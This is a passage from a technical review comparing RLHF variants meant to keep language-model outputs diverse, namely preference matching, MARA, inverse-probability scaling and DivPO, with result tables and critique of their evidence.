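Neither constant affects which policy is best. For every policy, C₁ adds the same amount to the objective, and C₂/π averages to C₂ times the number of possible answers. The regularizer must therefore be −log π, whose average is the entropy, with a weight of 1. This is SPL with α = 1 and β = 0, so the reference model no longer influences the target.

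The reference model also keeps the text readable. OPT-1.3B, one of the two models in the experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so random strings of 100 tokens have an entropy of about 1,080. Readable text of the same length, with an entropy of 2 per token, has only 200. Without the reference model, the objective favors random strings unless the reward model scores them almost 900 points lower than readable text, and the reward model was not trained on such strings.

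In practice, the plain method made OPT-1.3B's output unreadable. The model's perplexity was 2,344, roughly equivalent to choosing evenly among 2,344 tokens at every step, while ordinary RLHF gave about 7. Llama-2-7B was damaged much less, with a perplexity of 7.2 compared with 5.5.

Xiao and colleagues fixed this by using −log π only for answers whose probability under the reference model exceeds a threshold, and the usual reverse KL penalty for the rest. In theory, the policy still matches the reward model's preferences among the answers above the threshold.

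To measure the match, they sampled two answers to each prompt and compared how the policy and the reward model divided preference between them. Their "preference-matching divergence" is the KL divergence between the two splits. These are the results behind their headline improvements of 29% and 41%:

| Model and method | Preference-matching divergence | Length in tokens | Entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
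| Llama-2-7B, ordinary RLHF | 2.23 | 108 | 1.05 | 4.82 |
| Llama-2-7B, conditional matching | 1.57 | 254 | 0.79 | 5.64 |
| OPT-1.3B, ordinary RLHF | 1.16 | 110 | 1.85 | 6.81 |
| OPT-1.3B, conditional matching | 0.68 | 229 | 1.71 | 7.08 |

The match improved but remained poor. A policy that always chose an answer the reward model gave only 20% would have a divergence of 1.61, about the same as the tuned Llama model. The Llama comparison uses β = 1, where the improvement was largest. At β = 0.1, the divergence fell only from 1.53 to 1.33.

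Entropy fell in both models, even though the method is built around an entropy bonus. Answers became more than twice as long, possibly because of the thresholds. These ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, far above the probability of almost any complete answer, so the program presumably applied them to single tokens. If so, the reward for each token above the threshold is higher by −log π_ref than under reverse KL. This extra reward is never negative, so it accumulates as the answer grows.

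Answer length could also have improved the match for reasons unrelated to preferences. Many answers seem to have reached a limit of about 256 tokens, and answers of equal length tend to have more similar probabilities. The measure compares the policy with the reward model, so it cannot show whether the policy moved closer to what people prefer.

### Extra reward for rare good answers

Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), from GX-Chen and colleagues, keeps the KL penalty and changes the reward. The developer chooses a threshold for a good answer. Among the sampled answers that reach it, the program picks the one most likely under the reference model as an anchor, z. Every good answer y then gets the reward

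r(z) + β · log( π_ref(z)/π_ref(y) ),

and the other answers keep their original rewards. With this reward, π_ref(y) cancels in the reverse KL target, and every good answer has the same target probability. At β = 0.1, an answer 15 times rarer than an equally good anchor needs a bonus of only 0.27.

GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA on a prompt asking the model to pick 1 or 2 at random, where nearly all their runs with plain reverse or forward KL had collapsed onto one number. Many of the MARA runs gave both numbers about equally often and still followed the required format. The plain objective's target already included both numbers, so MARA evidently improved both the target and the policy that training reached.

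They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chatbot requests with a learned reward model, counting the highest-scoring answers in each batch as good. The table shows results on a separate set of creative prompts, with ten answers to each. RLOO is the reinforcement learning method they added MARA to, and "different answers" estimates how many of the ten differ in substance.

| Method | Reward from a second model | Variety of wording | Embedding diversity | Different answers |
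|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA raised quality and variety of wording, but embedding diversity did not improve and stayed below its level before training. The forward KL version gave 0.74 more distinct answers than RLOO, about twice the standard error of the difference. The reverse KL version gave 0.26 more than RLOO, which is within the noise. The proof that good answers become equally likely covers only reverse KL, so it does not explain why the forward KL version did better.

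Giving all good answers equal probability is a poor way to represent a population. Suppose 55% of people favor one answer and 10% favor another. If both pass the threshold, MARA is designed to make them equally likely. If the less popular answer falls below the threshold, MARA does nothing to raise its probability.

GX-Chen and colleagues point out that MARA in effect reduces the KL penalty for high-reward answers. This also weakens the usual safeguard against reward-model errors.

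### Dividing the reward by an answer's frequency

Inverse-probability scaling, the method in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, targets an imbalance in the training updates. In ordinary training, the update to an answer's logit is its probability multiplied by its advantage. Suppose a policy gives two equally good answers 60% and 20% of the time and a bad one the other 20%. The more common good answer then gets an update three times as large as the other good answer does, and its lead grows.

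Dividing each reward by the answer's current probability removes this effect. The logit of answer i then changes at the rate

r_i − p_i · Σ r_k,

where p_i is the answer's probability and the sum runs over all answers. This is zero when p_i = r_i / Σ r_k, so each answer's share is proportional to its reward.

That target suits tasks where rewards are never negative and zero means worthless. Bradley-Terry rewards have no natural zero, so an 80–20 preference could correspond to rewards of 1.39 and 0, which would give a 100–0 split, or to 2.39 and 1, which would give about 70–30. To get 80–20, a developer would have to use the exponential of the reward instead.

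The program estimates an answer's probability from its frequency in a GRPO group and sets a minimum value to avoid dividing by very small numbers. The main test used HypoSpace, a benchmark of reasoning problems whose valid answers can all be listed. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the method raised the share of valid answers found from 16% to 44% for causal graphs, from 32% to 90% for three-dimensional structures, and from 9.5% to 61% for Boolean rules. All these runs included a KL penalty.

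The results depend on the settings. The 44% was the best of 15 combinations of group size and minimum probability, and with groups of four answers the method found only 18%. Free text poses a larger problem. If every answer in a group is worded differently, all have the same frequency, so dividing by that frequency scales every reward equally and GRPO's normalization cancels the change. Using the method for opinions or stories would require a reliable way to group answers by meaning. The method also does not work directly with PPO, which relies on a learned value function.

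### Choosing rarer winners for the preference pairs

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, kept the reward model and the DPO loss unchanged but chose different training pairs. Their method, DivPO, samples a pool of answers to each prompt and scores them. It takes the most unusual answer from a high-scoring group as the winner and the least unusual from a low-scoring group as the loser, whereas standard practice pairs the best answer with the worst. A setting controls how far the groups extend from the top and bottom scores. DivPO can measure how unusual an answer is by its probability under the model, the frequency of its words or an assessment by another language model.

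In one DivPO experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct invented people, each with a first name, birthplace and job. Before DivPO training, the model named more than 10% of them Astrid. After online DivPO training, which builds new preference pairs from the current model's answers, the people's attributes were up to 30% more diverse than with the original model and up to 45.6% more diverse than with online DPO. In story writing, DivPO increased diversity by 74.6%, with win rates similar to standard methods.

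Because all correctly formatted descriptions had the same reward, rarity alone decided which one was preferred. Training on a fixed set of pairs could therefore keep lowering the probability of an initially common answer even after it had become rare. Online training avoids this by measuring rarity again as the model changes, which may be one reason it produced more diversity than offline training. Lanchantin and colleagues also added pairs of valid and invalid descriptions to keep quality from falling.

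DivPO's target has no simple formula because it depends on the pool of answers, the measure of rarity and the size of the groups. None of these reflects how many people hold a view. DivPO gives the same boost to an opinion held by half the population and one held by almost nobody if the model produces them equally rarely and both score well.

### Diversity, calibration and minority share

The table summarizes the evidence for each method:

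| Method | Diversity | Factual calibration | Minority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPL | Improved | Improved on multiple-choice questions | Proportional in theory; political answers became more varied, but without a human comparison |
| Preference matching | Entropy fell | Not tested | Closer to the reward model's preferences, not compared with a population |
| MARA | Improved on some measures, not embedding diversity | Not tested | Not tested |
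| Inverse-probability scaling | Improved where answers can be counted | Not tested | Not tested |
| DivPO | Improved | Not tested | Not tested |

SPL has the broadest support, but its gains came at different values of α. Small increases helped when models made repeated attempts at mathematics problems. Proportional representation requires a much larger α, and quality fell at that level.

The sizes of the gains can't be compared across papers. GX-Chen et al. and *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* both tested their methods on a drug-design task with the same reward function, quality threshold and limit of 10,000 evaluations. Yet their shared baseline algorithm found 6,569 high-scoring molecules in one paper and 5,695 in the other. That difference of 874 molecules is larger than MARA's 265-molecule improvement over the baseline.

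The methods also have different targets. On the earlier question about income inequality, where opinion split 55%, 20%, 15% and 10%, preference matching targets those shares, while MARA targets 25% for each answer if all four pass its threshold. Xiao and colleagues want an exact match only on questions of opinion, not of fact, but their training objective applies the same rule to every prompt.
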